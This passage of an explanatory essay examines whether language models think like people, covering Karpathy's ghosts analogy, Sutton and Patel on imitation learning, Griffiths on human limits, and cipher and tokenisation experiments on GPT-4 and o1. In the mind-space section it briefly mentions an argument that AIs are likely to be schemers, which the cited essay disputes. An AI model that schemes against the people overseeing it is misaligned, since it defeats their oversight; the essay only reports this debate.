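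Some of the flaws he had complained about didn't last long. In October 2025 he called much of the agents' work "slop". In the 2026 conversation he said that since December their code had mostly been fine, and that he couldn't remember when he had last corrected it.

### Planes and birds

Karpathy suggests that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds. The comparison makes it easy to imagine language models staying different from animals even as they improve. Planes and birds obey the same aerodynamics and both get lift from wings, but planes get their thrust from engines instead of flapping. That difference has lasted through more than a century of progress, and it isn't a sign that aviation is immature.

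Planes have stayed unlike birds, though, mostly because there is little demand for anything else. People have built machines that fly by flapping, but airlines want to move hundreds of people across an ocean and don't need a bird's ability to land on a branch. If the comparison with AI holds, it supports a lasting difference only where customers don't want the human feature. People do want AI to understand a vague request, notice when someone is upset and learn a new job, so there is much more reason to copy human minds than there was to copy birds.

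The comparison also leaves out how airliners and language models were made. Developers train language models to reproduce what people wrote. If engineers had built the first airliner in a similar way, by adjusting an enormous, flexible machine until it reproduced recordings of birds, it might well have flapped its wings. They didn't, so we can't learn from the comparison how much human thinking a language model picks up along with the writing.

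### Is pretraining like evolution or like a lifetime?

Critics have objected more to the analogy between pretraining and evolution than to the description of language models as ghosts. Two years before Karpathy's post, Quintin Pope criticised comparisons between evolution and AI training in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He was arguing against a forecast that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities did after we began to accumulate culture, but his criticism also applies to the pretraining analogy.

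In most species, what an animal learns during its life dies with it. It passes on only its genes, which natural selection changes very slowly. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while evolution takes a single step. Humans partly avoided this loss by teaching their children. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learned survived in its culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

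Pretraining differs from evolution in that developers train one big model and keep everything it has learned, rather than raising millions of small models, deleting them all and slightly adjusting the design for the next batch. This looks more like a single very long education in much of humanity's culture.

Patel put a related objection to Karpathy in the October interview. The parameters of a trained model are the counterpart of a finished brain, but a sperm and an egg contain no brain, so one has to grow. And DNA has nowhere near enough room to list the brain's connections. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador had argued the same in 2019, and the arithmetic is short. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes two bits to record. A common estimate for the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, is 100 trillion. Even a single bit for each synapse,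 enough to mark it as strong or weak, would need far more space than there is:

$$\frac{10^{14}\ \text{synapses} \times 1\ \text{bit}}{3.1 \times 10^{9}\ \text{letters} \times 2\ \text{bits}} \approx 16{,}000$$

Recording which of about 86 billion neurons lies at the other end of each connection would take about 36 bits per synapse, and the full list would need nearly 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Patel put the genome at three gigabytes, about four times the 0.8 gigabytes calculated here. Even with his figure, storing one bit per synapse would need over 4,000 times the genome's capacity.

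So evolution must supply ways of learning from experience and rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell connect to which. Karpathy agreed; he spoke of a "miraculous compression" and accepted that the genome encodes learning algorithms that take over after birth.

The zebra example is consistent with this calculation. A short set of rules can produce a large and regular structure, and the circuits for running may be small and repetitive enough for the genome to specify. But the calculation does rule out a genome that stores a brain the way a file stores a trained model. The genome is closer to the network's design and training code, both of which engineers write. On that view, a language model starts with much less built in than a zebra does, and pretraining corresponds to childhood.

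Karpathy partly answered this when he told Patel that pretraining both fills the network with knowledge and builds circuits for solving problems. Some of these circuits let a model pick up a pattern from the text it is given, without any change to its parameters. Patel had similarly suggested that pretraining produces this ability much as evolution produced our ability to learn. Pretraining does resemble evolution in this respect, but it also teaches the model facts that genomes don't encode, such as the capital of France.

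Neither analogy can settle whether machine cognition will stay unlike human cognition. If pretraining is like evolution, a model's origin in text may be hard for later training to undo, though breeders have changed animals a good deal. If pretraining is like a childhood, the model's was unusual, and developers could give the next model a better one, though people differ in how far they get over their childhoods.

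### Patel's defence of imitation

Patel (2025) thinks Sutton draws too sharp a line between imitating people and learning from rewards, and argues in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that pretraining is itself reinforcement learning with a very short horizon. The model guesses one token at a time, and its reward depends on how well it predicted that token.

A little mathematics shows how far this is true. Let $x^*$ be the token that really came next. Suppose the model picks a token $a$ at random, according to its own probabilities, and gets a reward $r$ of 1 if $a$ is $x^*$ and 0 otherwise. A basic form of reinforcement learning then changes the parameters, on average, by an amount proportional to

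$$\mathbb{E}\left[r\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a)\right] = p_\theta(x^*)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x^*)$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which to move the parameters. Pretraining moves them along $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x^*)$. The direction is the same, so Patel is right that the two are related. But the step in reinforcement learning is smaller by a factor of $p_\theta(x^*)$. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.01, it has to guess about a hundred times before it earns one reward, whereas pretraining simply shows it the answer. That is why imitation makes such a good start.

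The calculation doesn't remove Sutton's objection, because the text continues in the same way whatever the model guesses, whereas a squirrel that jumps for the wrong branch ends up somewhere new. Patel grants that imitation only teaches a model what a person was likely to say, but he thinks it plainly helps the model learn from real results later, because pretrained models have since won Olympiad medals and written working programs, and nobody knows how to train a network to do these things from scratch. He compares telling developers to skip the human data to telling someone who pasteurises milk not to heat it because it will be served cold.

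He also thinks AI development reverses the order of evolution. Evolution made agents that pursue rewards, some of which later learned to imitate, whereas developers made an imitator first and now hope that enough reinforcement learning will turn it into an agent with goals. He expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence first and the systems they then build to follow Sutton's vision, which would make ghosts an intermediate stage in the history of AI.

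### Whether a ghost is closer to us than a squirrel is

The title of Karpathy's post contrasts ghosts with animals, but the alien-minds thesis compares machines with people, who are unusual animals. Unlike a squirrel, a language model can explain a joke, translate a letter and prove a theorem, and it learned to do so from people. But a squirrel is more like us in other ways, because it has a body, feels fear and hunger, and learns something new every day.

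Sutton thinks the second set of features matters far more. He told Patel that if we understood a squirrel, "we'd be almost all the way there", because language is only a thin layer on top. Patel replied with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic, which takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. Nobody could reason them all out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted the example but still called such imitation a small addition to trial and error. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, he also called it hubristic to stress what sets humans apart, and he praised the squirrel's ability to get into any bird feeder.

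A small addition can still make most of the difference. People, unlike squirrels, have built rockets, but only because they inherited thousands of years of other people's discoveries. A language model inherits much of this knowledge too. If "cognition" means what people do when they write a contract or work out a proof, the model is probably closer to us than a squirrel is, at least in what it can do and perhaps in the concepts it uses. The squirrel is probably closer if the word means wanting things and caring what happens to oneself.

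Showing that language models aren't animals doesn't yet show that they are unlike people. Much of what they lack, such as hunger and bodily fear, is common to humans and other animals, and much of what they have is otherwise found only in humans. Karpathy partly concedes this. He calls language models humanity's "first contact" with a non-animal intelligence, but says they remain rooted in animal intelligence because they have digested so many human artefacts, which is why he chose the word "ghost".

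By 2026 Sutton had softened his position a little, or at least put it more gently. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton had left the programmer John Carmack's company, Keen, and founded Oak Lab with Javed to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. In the podcast, Sutton described animals as an inspiration, not a constraint, and said that prior knowledge and new learning should work together. Javed did not object to any amount of pretraining. He said the big disagreement is over models that stop learning when people start to use them.

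He contrasted this with people who lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they can relearn by watching their feet. A contributor to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a discussion on LessWrong, argued that a whole system can go on learning even if the language model inside it doesn't, for example by keeping notes. This approach might work for learning a client's preferences, but it seems less promising for something like learning to walk again.

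When a model's parameters keep changing, each new lesson tends to damage old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks it can be solved by letting some parameters change quickly while most hardly change at all, and by continually adding new, randomly set units for the network to learn with. Javed doubts that developers could apply these methods to a finished model, because a network has to learn how to learn from the start of training. If he is right, existing models will never acquire animals' ability to keep learning, but new models trained by another method could.

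## Theoretical reasons for the difference to last or to fade

Sutton and Karpathy ask what animals have that machines lack, while the psychologist and computer scientist Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, examined the human limits that machines don't share. People have short lives, one brain each and no way to copy its contents to anyone else. Griffiths argued that these limits on time, computation and communication explain much of human intelligence. He expected that even superhuman machines would leave "a flavor of intelligence that remains uniquely human".

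### Minds shaped by their limits

People have short lives and can't wait for thousands of examples before they recognise a tiger. They have to learn from little data, which takes strong inductive biases, meaning anything other than the data that influences what a learner concludes. A machine's developers can usually collect more data instead. GPT-3 trained on over 400 billion tokens, and Griffiths calculates that a person speaking 150 words a minute without stopping would need more than 5,000 years to say that much.

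People have a fixed amount of computing power, so they break problems into parts. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube take around 50 moves and work through subgoals, such as finishing one side. Computers have shown that 20 moves are always enough, but the shortest solutions follow no pattern that a person could learn from a booklet. Go experts similarly found some AI systems' moves alien because they couldn't see their purpose. The systems had chosen these moves for a small expected advantage many turns later.

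Griffiths describes the trade-off with a formula for choosing how to think:

$$\max_c\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}_{p_c(x\mid a)}[u(x)] - \text{cost}(c)\right]$$

Here $c$ is a way of thinking a problem through, $a$ is an action, $u(x)$ is the value of outcome $x$, and $p_c$ gives the probabilities that $c$ arrives at. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quick guess leads to a choice worth 70 on average and a long calculation to one worth 80. For a person, the time and effort of calculating might reduce that value by 15, which makes guessing better, by 70 to 65. For a machine, the reduction might be only 1, which makes calculating better, by 79 to 70. The person and the machine have the same goal and both choose sensibly, but they think differently.

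People can't copy what they know into another brain, so they need language and teaching, and they build institutions such as scientific journals to collect what individuals learn. A machine can pass on its data directly. Griffiths notes that it wouldn't matter much if a tiger ate one copy, as long as another copy had its experience.

The argument therefore implies that machines can do without fast learning, subgoals, teaching and language. Language models fit the prediction about fast learning, since they need far more text than a child does. But they use language, and they often break a problem into steps in their chains of thought. They learned from the writing of people who had all three limits, and that writing is full of plans, lessons and explanations. A model can pick up habits from it without having the limits that produced them, though later training may weaken any that nothing rewards.

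*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) argues that people and AI systems share some constraints, because both have to build internal states from incomplete observations and act on them. That is true, but the limits differ enormously in size. *Less is More* (2025) points out that scarce energy drastically restricts how much a brain can process at once, whereas current AI can synthesise thousands of texts.

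Griffiths expects machines to resemble us more when they face the problems humans face. Software that adapts to a new user, for example, has to learn quickly or lose the user. A distant space probe would face all three limits at once, because it has little power, must act on its own and can exchange only small amounts of data with Earth, slowly. Most machines, though, don't need to be so self-sufficient.

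*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes measuring a system's competence separately from how close its constraints are to ours, including its senses, possible actions, energy, memory and timescale. These measurements could test Griffiths's claim. If Griffiths is right, then among equally competent systems, those with more humanlike limits should make more humanlike mistakes.

### The size of the space of possible minds

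In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote about the structure of "the space of possible minds". *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) explains that the phrase covers the minds of animals and extraterrestrials, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone might build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, popularized the idea in 2008. In the short version in Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, everyone who has ever lived is a single tiny dot in this space, because we all have the same kind of brain, and "artificial intelligence" refers to everything outside the dot.

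*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) equates minds with software and proves that there are infinitely many. But infinitely many minds could still be similar, just as the infinitely many numbers between 2 and 2.1 are all close together.

Arbital concludes that a claim about all possible AIs is much more doubtful than a claim about at least one. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that an intelligent machine must think like a person, but it also counts against the claim that the difference is permanent. "No system that learns by predicting text will ever think as we do" is a claim about every member of a huge class, and a single exception would refute it.

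People often go further and say that a randomly chosen mind would almost certainly be alien. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form of this reasoning: there are many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. But we usually know something about how the choice is made. With 26 letters and a space, there are about $10^{143}$ possible strings of 100 characters, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Yet a random line from a library book almost never is, because writers don't pick letters at random. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, disputes a similar argument that AIs are likely to be schemers because schemers could have so many different goals.

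Developers use a few related designs and train them largely on human writing, so they don't pick at random from the space of possible minds. In a discussion under MinibearRex's 2012 repost of Yudkowsky's essay, a commenter asked about the AIs that people could invent in the near future, which may be a very small part of that space. A defender of the alien-minds thesis can answer that this part is still far from human minds, because training is so unlike evolution. That may be right, but the argument then depends on how training works, not on the size of the space.

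### Eyes, octopuses and shared problems

An octopus's eye and a human eye both use a lens to focus light onto a layer of light-sensitive cells. Our last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and had nothing so elaborate, so the two lineages evolved this design separately. Biologists call this convergent evolution, and it happened with eyes because the physics of light leaves few good ways to form a sharp image. The details still differ. In our eyes, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit. In an octopus's eye, they run behind the cells, so there is no blind spot.

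Octopuses can open jars and learn mazes, though more than half of their neurons are in their arms. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* calls them a "second experiment" in the evolution of intelligence, an idea it takes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. If nervous systems as different as ours and theirs can both solve new problems, a third kind of system might also do so in a way we would recognise. But most octopuses live only a year or two, hatch without parents to learn from, and have developed nothing like our culture. They therefore resemble us only where their lives pose similar problems. The article adds that octopuses are still our cousins, which eat, mate and die, and that AI is much further from us.

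Griffiths also believes in convergence at one level. In an interview on Brain Inspired, *BI 233 Tom Griffiths* (2026), he said that the way to find laws of thought for any intelligent organism in the universe is to look at the problems all such organisms share and the ideal solutions to those problems. He thinks logic, probability and decision theory already describe those solutions well. If a doctor and a language model both judge correctly how likely a patient is to be ill after a positive test, they must arrive at the same number.

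Systems that converge on the same solution needn't arrive at it in the same way. On the Mindscape podcast, Griffiths said that there are many ways to approximate an ideal solution, and that different ones suit different circumstances. So convergence is a good reason to expect similar answers from capable systems, but a weaker reason to expect similar procedures. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis makes the bolder claim that different networks come to represent the world alike as they improve.

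Convergence also depends on machines and humans solving the same problems. A language model is first trained to predict text, and Griffiths expects a system's behavior to reflect the tasks that shaped it, an idea he and his colleagues call the teleological approach. Predicting what people write about the world overlaps a great deal with understanding the world, but the two aren't identical.

### Human concepts and human repairs

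Language models can acquire human ways of thinking more directly than octopuses can, because they learn from what people wrote. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a 2023 essay by Jacob Cannell, describes training on the internet as "(partially) distilling human minds". A system that predicts a novel well has to distinguish embarrassment from guilt, since embarrassed characters behave differently from guilty ones. Cannell says his view predicted that language models would share many of our biases and limitations, including our trouble multiplying large numbers.

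One commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* objected that imitating people's errors doesn't require the kind of thinking that produced them. Another compared language models to a realistic statue with painted-on warts, and pointed to odd strings of text that made early models behave in ways no person would. These are good objections to inferring from human-like output that models use human procedures. They are less convincing against the claim that models share human concepts, because it is hard to see how a system could predict so much human writing without tracking many of the distinctions people make.

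Developers also remove differences deliberately. Griffiths acknowledged on Mindscape that developers had found tricks to get around some of the failures his laboratory had studied. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that discussed much deeper changes, such as giving AI a body to explore with and a developmental phase like early childhood. Fellous and his colleagues suspect that general intelligence requires a body. If they are right, developers have a practical reason to make machines more like us.

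But developers mostly fix what people notice. Suppose a model has 1,000 odd gaps in its abilities, and users find 900 of them, which developers then fix. The model will seem normal to nearly everyone, but it will still have the 100 gaps nobody has found. If Karpathy is right about commercial selection, some gaps will survive even after people notice them.

The Algorithmic Bridge pictures AI's abilities as a spiky star whose spikes grow while the gaps between them stay deep, which would make the unevenness permanent. The essay gives no reason why the gaps would stay deep, and the large jump in Gemini's score on visual puzzles shows that at least some can close quickly. Its better point is that human abilities are uneven too, and look even to us only because we chose the tasks.

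### Two learners and one set of heights

A small example shows how two systems can agree for a long time and still be different. Two learners receive the heights of typical children aged 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, which are 102, 114, 126, 138 and 150 centimetres. One learner finds the straight line that fits best. Here the line passes through every point:

$$\text{height} = 78 + 6 \times \text{age}$$

The other learner joins neighbouring points and, beyond the last point, keeps repeating the last height. Both predict 120 centimetres for a seven-year-old, and no test on ages from 4 to 12 could tell them apart. For a 40-year-old, the first predicts 318 centimetres and the second 150. If a typical adult is 170 centimetres tall, the first prediction is 148 centimetres too high and the second is 20 centimetres too low.

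Measuring another thousand typical children between 4 and 12 would change neither prediction. But suppose both learners also receive the heights of adults aged 20, 30 and 40, all 170 centimetres. The learner that joins the points now predicts the right height at every age in the data. The best straight line becomes roughly $113.4 + 1.79 \times \text{age}$, which gives much better predictions for 40-year-olds but worse ones for small children.

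| Ages in the data | Age to predict | Straight line | Joined points | Typical height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 12 | 7 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 4 to 12 | 40 | 318 | 150 | 170 |
| 4 to 12, and 20, 30 and 40 | 40 | 185 | 170 | 170 |
| 4 to 12, and 20, 30 and 40 | 4 | 121 | 102 | 102 |

More data closes a gap between two learners if it covers the cases where they disagree and if both can represent the true pattern. A learner that can only fit straight lines can't match a curved pattern, however much data it gets. An engineer could let it fit curves, but that would change the learner.

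People and language models may be related in a similar way. Familiar tasks are like the ages from 4 to 12, because both have plenty of experience with them and similar answers reveal little about how either works. Keller and Eisenmann describe a case from the time of GPT-3.5, based on a classic psychological test. Someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model must say what that person believes is inside. The model passed the usual version, but when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, it often missed that the person would see the popcorn and no longer believe the label. Unlike most people, the model had never handled a transparent bag and had only text to go on. Later researchers found that spelling out what a transparent bag lets someone see removed many such errors.

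More text about transparent bags would probably have closed that gap, but more text can't close every such gap. If a situation has 12 features and each can take ten values, there are a trillion combinations, and a billion different examples cover at most a tenth of one percent of them. For the rest, a learner has to rely on its inductive biases. Two learners with similar biases will tend to agree on new cases, so the question is whether a model's biases are like ours.

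Developers could try to make them so. Griffiths describes a method called metalearning, which trains a network's starting point as well as the network. An inner loop adjusts the network slightly for each of many tasks, and an outer loop changes the starting parameters so that these small adjustments work well:

$$\min_\theta \sum_t L_t\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta L_t(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of starting parameters, $L_t$ is the loss on task $t$, and $\alpha$ is the size of the adjustment. In the heights example, the tasks might be the growth records of puppies, calves and foals. A flexible enough network could learn from them that young animals eventually stop growing, and would then need only a few children's heights to make a sensible prediction of adult height.

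Griffiths argued on Mindscape that giving AI more human biases would lead it to more human solutions. He said current systems need about 5,000 years of speech to match a five-year-old, and even then they might differ from the child in ways that don't show from outside. But he also thinks a system with our biases would be less likely to find solutions that people miss.

### How permanent each argument would make the difference

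None of these arguments shows that every transformer that predicts tokens must differ from a human mind. Griffiths explains why developers don't have to give machines human limits, but they could still do so. Different inductive biases would make the difference last only until someone trained a model with better ones. The arguments that the difference will fade are also incomplete, because each applies to only some of the ways a mind can be alien.

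*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares predict "fundamentally alien" AIs without offering a theory that data could refute. The arguments in this section can be tested against data, except the one about the size of mind space, which yields no prediction without an account of how developers choose from that space.

| Argument | What it would support if sound | What would count against it |
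|---|---|---|
| Machines lack human limits | The difference lasts while data, computing power and copying stay cheap | Systems with tighter, more human limits think no more like people than equally capable systems without them |
| The space of minds is large | Likeness isn't guaranteed, but no grade of permanence follows | Very different designs, trained on very different data, all turn out human-like |
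| Learners have different inductive biases | The difference lasts until developers change the design or the starting point | Models and people keep giving the same answers, and making the same mistakes, on tasks unlike anything in the training text |
| Shared problems have similar solutions | Differences in answers fade, though differences in procedure may remain | As models become more capable, their answers to the same problems diverge |
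| Human text carries human concepts | Differences fade for concepts that people write about | Models get better at predicting human writing while the concepts inside them become less like ours |
| Developers repair gaps | Differences fade where people notice them and will pay | Repaired failures keep returning, generation after generation, when someone slightly changes the task |

Any test of these predictions has to use tasks that are new to the models. Once researchers publish a puzzle that models fail, developers can train models on it, and text about it can enter the training data of later models. A correct answer may then show only that the training data covered the puzzle.

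## Experiments on next-word prediction and tokens

Griffiths argues that the tasks that shape a system also shape its behaviour. If so, someone who knows how developers train a language model should be able to predict some of its mistakes. McCoy, Yao and colleagues, including Griffiths, tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They worked out which easy tasks should be hard for a language model, then tried eleven tasks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

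### Predicting mistakes from training

Their teleological approach takes its name from the Greek *telos*, meaning goal. Their example from biology is Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds each year and digs them up months later. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on buried seeds. A biologist could have guessed this difference from the birds' feeding habits alone.

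A system built for one job can have trouble with another. Language models are first trained to predict the next word of internet text, but people also use them to do sums and break codes. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected the models to do better at tasks that often appear in text than at rare ones. They also expected better results when the right answer has a high output probability, meaning that it is likely as a piece of ordinary text, and a smaller benefit when the question is likely text. They predicted these effects even for tasks with exactly one right answer, where it shouldn't matter how likely the answer is as text.

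"Embers of Autoregression" claimed only that some tasks would be harder for the models than others, not that any would be impossible. Better scores in later models don't refute this unless the gap between the easier and harder versions of a task closes too. The paper left post-training out of the analysis because it was much shorter than pretraining. That was reasonable for GPT-4, but the omission matters more now that developers do much more reinforcement learning.

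### What GPT-4 got wrong in 2023

McCoy and colleagues varied output probability by using three sets of sentences. The most likely set was 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the less likely set, they swapped in odd words of the same length, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled those words to make the least likely set, with sentences like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The researchers reversed the word order of the sentences or put them into a simple code, and the models had to recover the originals.

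One code was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "own" becomes "bja". Decoding it requires counting but no knowledge of English, yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and only 13% of the shuffled ones. Other tasks compared a common operation with a rare one.

| Task | Easier version | GPT-4 | Harder version | GPT-4 |
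|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | Ordinary sentence | 51% | Shuffled words | 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | Ordinary sentence | 97% | Shuffled words | 53% |
| Turn Pig Latin into English | Ordinary sentence | 83% | Shuffled words | 28% |
| Make an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
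| Sort numbers | Ascending order | 82% | Descending order | 80% |

The two sorting tasks are the most convincing part. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions, which counts against the objection that working backwards is simply harder. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, but it mentions alphabetical order roughly 150 times as often as its reverse.

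On shift ciphers, GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. It also had some success with a shift of 13, but stayed below 3% on all the others. Shifts of one, three and 13 appear often in web text, because one is the obvious choice for explaining the idea, Julius Caesar used three, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. A person who could decode shifts of one and three could also decode a shift of two, so GPT-4 seems to have learned three specific ciphers without learning the general method of shifting letters. Frequency doesn't fully explain the results, though, since 13 was by far the most common shift in the sample of web text and GPT-4 did better on one and three.

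GPT-4's wrong answers were often better English than the right ones. It changed "a bridge of their owl" to "a bridge of their own" and "collaborate with otters" to "collaborate with others". When decoding a cipher that shifted each letter by ten places, it turned a sentence about a university professor into "To be or not to be". On one view, these errors come from the underlying network and not from the Assistant character. A tired human proofreader might also read "owl" as "own", but wouldn't make the decoding error.

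### How a likely answer can beat the right one

McCoy and colleagues explain these errors with Bayes' rule, which combines evidence with what one expected beforehand:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{code}) \propto P(\text{code}\mid\text{answer})\times P(\text{answer})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the code, and the second how likely it is as English. Suppose a model has decoded "Are they now building a bridge of their" and has one word left, "bjy". The right answer is "owl". The model has learned the cipher imperfectly, so it gives a small probability to the idea that "own" would also come out as "bjy". With invented numbers, and ignoring all other words, the calculation looks like this:

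| Answer | Fit with the code | Probability as English | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| owl | 0.9 | 0.0002 | 0.00018 | 4% |
| own | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 96% |

The code favours "owl" by 45 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" in English, so "own" wins by about 22 to 1. The evidence from the code was correct, and the model gave it some weight but not enough.

If the model were better at the cipher and gave "own" a fit of only 0.00001, "owl" would win with a share of about 99%. If it were perfect at the cipher, the fit of "own" would be zero, which would rule the word out however likely it was in English. When the model is very poor at a cipher, every answer fits about equally well, so its choice depends almost entirely on which answer is likely in English. This presumably explains why Hamlet appeared. A single cause can therefore explain why unlikely answers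 are hard and why they are hardest in rare ciphers.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model faces a problem of this form, not that it actually carries out this calculation. The formula also fits ordinary human reasoning. A person reading a smudged letter combines the marks on the page with a guess about what the writer meant, and is usually right to do so. GPT-4 seems unlike us in how uncertain it was about a rule that a child can apply with a pencil.

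*LinguDistill* (2026) offers a small test of what happens when the expectation gets stronger. It used training to restore language ability to a small model that reads images. The resulting model tended to turn strings of letters into real words, such as "PEAEC" into "peace", and misread 11 of 50 non-words. A comparison model with a weaker expectation of English misread four. A difference of seven items is small, and the training may have changed other things too, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

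### What changed when models began to reason

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in a chain of thought. o1 was a good test of the theory because it was trained to do more than predict text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reran some of the earlier tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

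The model o1 did much better than GPT-4, but it was still more accurate when the correct answer was a likely sentence. On the shift cipher, its accuracy rose from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. That gap of 45 percentage points is slightly wider than GPT-4's, although o1 scored higher on both groups of sentences.

The difference between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. For example, o1 made acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%. Because scores this high leave little room for a difference to show, McCoy and colleagues also tried harder versions. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 again sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded text shifted by 13 letters better than text shifted by 12, but only when the answers were unlikely sentences.

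The length of o1's hidden reasoning gave another measure of difficulty. On all four tasks that varied output probability, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, a difference that the nearly equal scores did not show.

The owl example shows why writing out the steps helps. If a model first writes that "b" stands for "o", "j" for "w" and "y" for "l", it no longer has to guess the code and the sentence at once. But it can still make mistakes when it puts the letters together. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, asked GPT-4o for a table of letter substitutions followed by the answer. Every properly formatted table was correct, yet with shifts of six and nine, GPT-4o got at most 10% of the answers right.

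When GPT-4o could answer freely, it listed the substitutions without being asked and decoded every text of real words with a shift of three. With the same shift, it decoded 28% of the texts of nonsense words. The common shift gave it no advantage on nonsense words, since it decoded 40% of them with a shift of six, but each group had 25 texts, so the difference is only three texts.

*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception to the frequency rule. The researchers gave 18 models three examples of a cipher and a new message to decode. The best model averaged 45% across nine ciphers. The full version of o1 scored 79% on Atbash, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, but 60% on the better-known shift of 13. Unlike in McCoy and colleagues' test, the models had to infer the rule, but the result still shows that a cipher's difficulty doesn't depend only on how often it appears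 in text.

### Whether the effect survives in newer models

The original finding still holds in part. Tests from 2026 show that models still do much worse on unfamiliar tasks when they have to answer without tools, and that their training text still affects how they reason. But these tests don't repeat the original comparison of likely and unlikely answers, so they don't show whether the best models of late 2026 would still write "own" for "owl".

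The largest gap appears in computer code. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 short programming problems. The top models solved all of them in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of five obscure languages, even when it could see what its program had done wrong and try again. The code-sharing site GitHub had about 685,000 projects labelled as Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare, two of the obscure languages.

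This is weaker evidence about the effect of frequency than GPT-4's trouble with a shift of two, because people designed these languages to be awkward. Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single punctuation mark, and most human programmers would dislike using it too. A cleaner test would compare Python with a new language that is as pleasant to use.

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested whether the answers a model rates as likely are usually right. They measured the probability that small open models assigned to an answer given the question, which isn't the same as how ordinary the answer sounds. Within a single test, answers with higher probability were usually right more often, especially in mathematics. But methods that pushed a model towards likelier answers didn't reliably make it more accurate. A model's confidence is therefore some evidence that its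 answer is right, but it can also be confident about the wrong word, as in the owl example.

An experiment that edited training text gives more direct evidence that the text matters. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made a small base model, Olmo-3-7B, begin its answers with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". The model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained by reinforcement learning. "Okay" opened 83% of the worked examples of reasoning in a late part of the model's training text, so the word had become a cue to reason.

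Wang and colleagues then replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that part of the text and repeated the training. When they made the new model begin with "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of the problems. A model trained on the unedited text solved 2.4% with the same opening, and sometimes made up a problem about chicken nuggets instead. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the useful opening more common, raising its probability from 0.14 to 0.65. If this is also true of larger models, some of the reasoning that reduces their dependence on familiar text is itself a habit learned from text. People have verbal habits too, but a student's ability to do algebra probably doesn't depend on saying an arbitrary word first.

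### How tokens hide letters and digits

Some of the famous mistakes may come from how text is split into tokens rather than from predicting text. In 2024 language models became notorious for answering that "strawberry" contains two r's. One common scheme splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry" and represents each piece as a number. The number for "berry" doesn't indicate that the piece contains two r's, so the model has to learn this from other text, such as people spelling the word out.

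That summer, people also noticed that several models ranked 9.11 as larger than 9.9. If "11" and "9" are each a single token, the models may have compared them as whole numbers. Another possible explanation is that 9.11 does come after 9.9 in software versions and Bible verses. Transluce, a research organisation, studied this error in a Llama model in 2024 and found that switching off neurons associated with Bible verses made the model more accurate. The tokens and the content of the training text may both have contributed.

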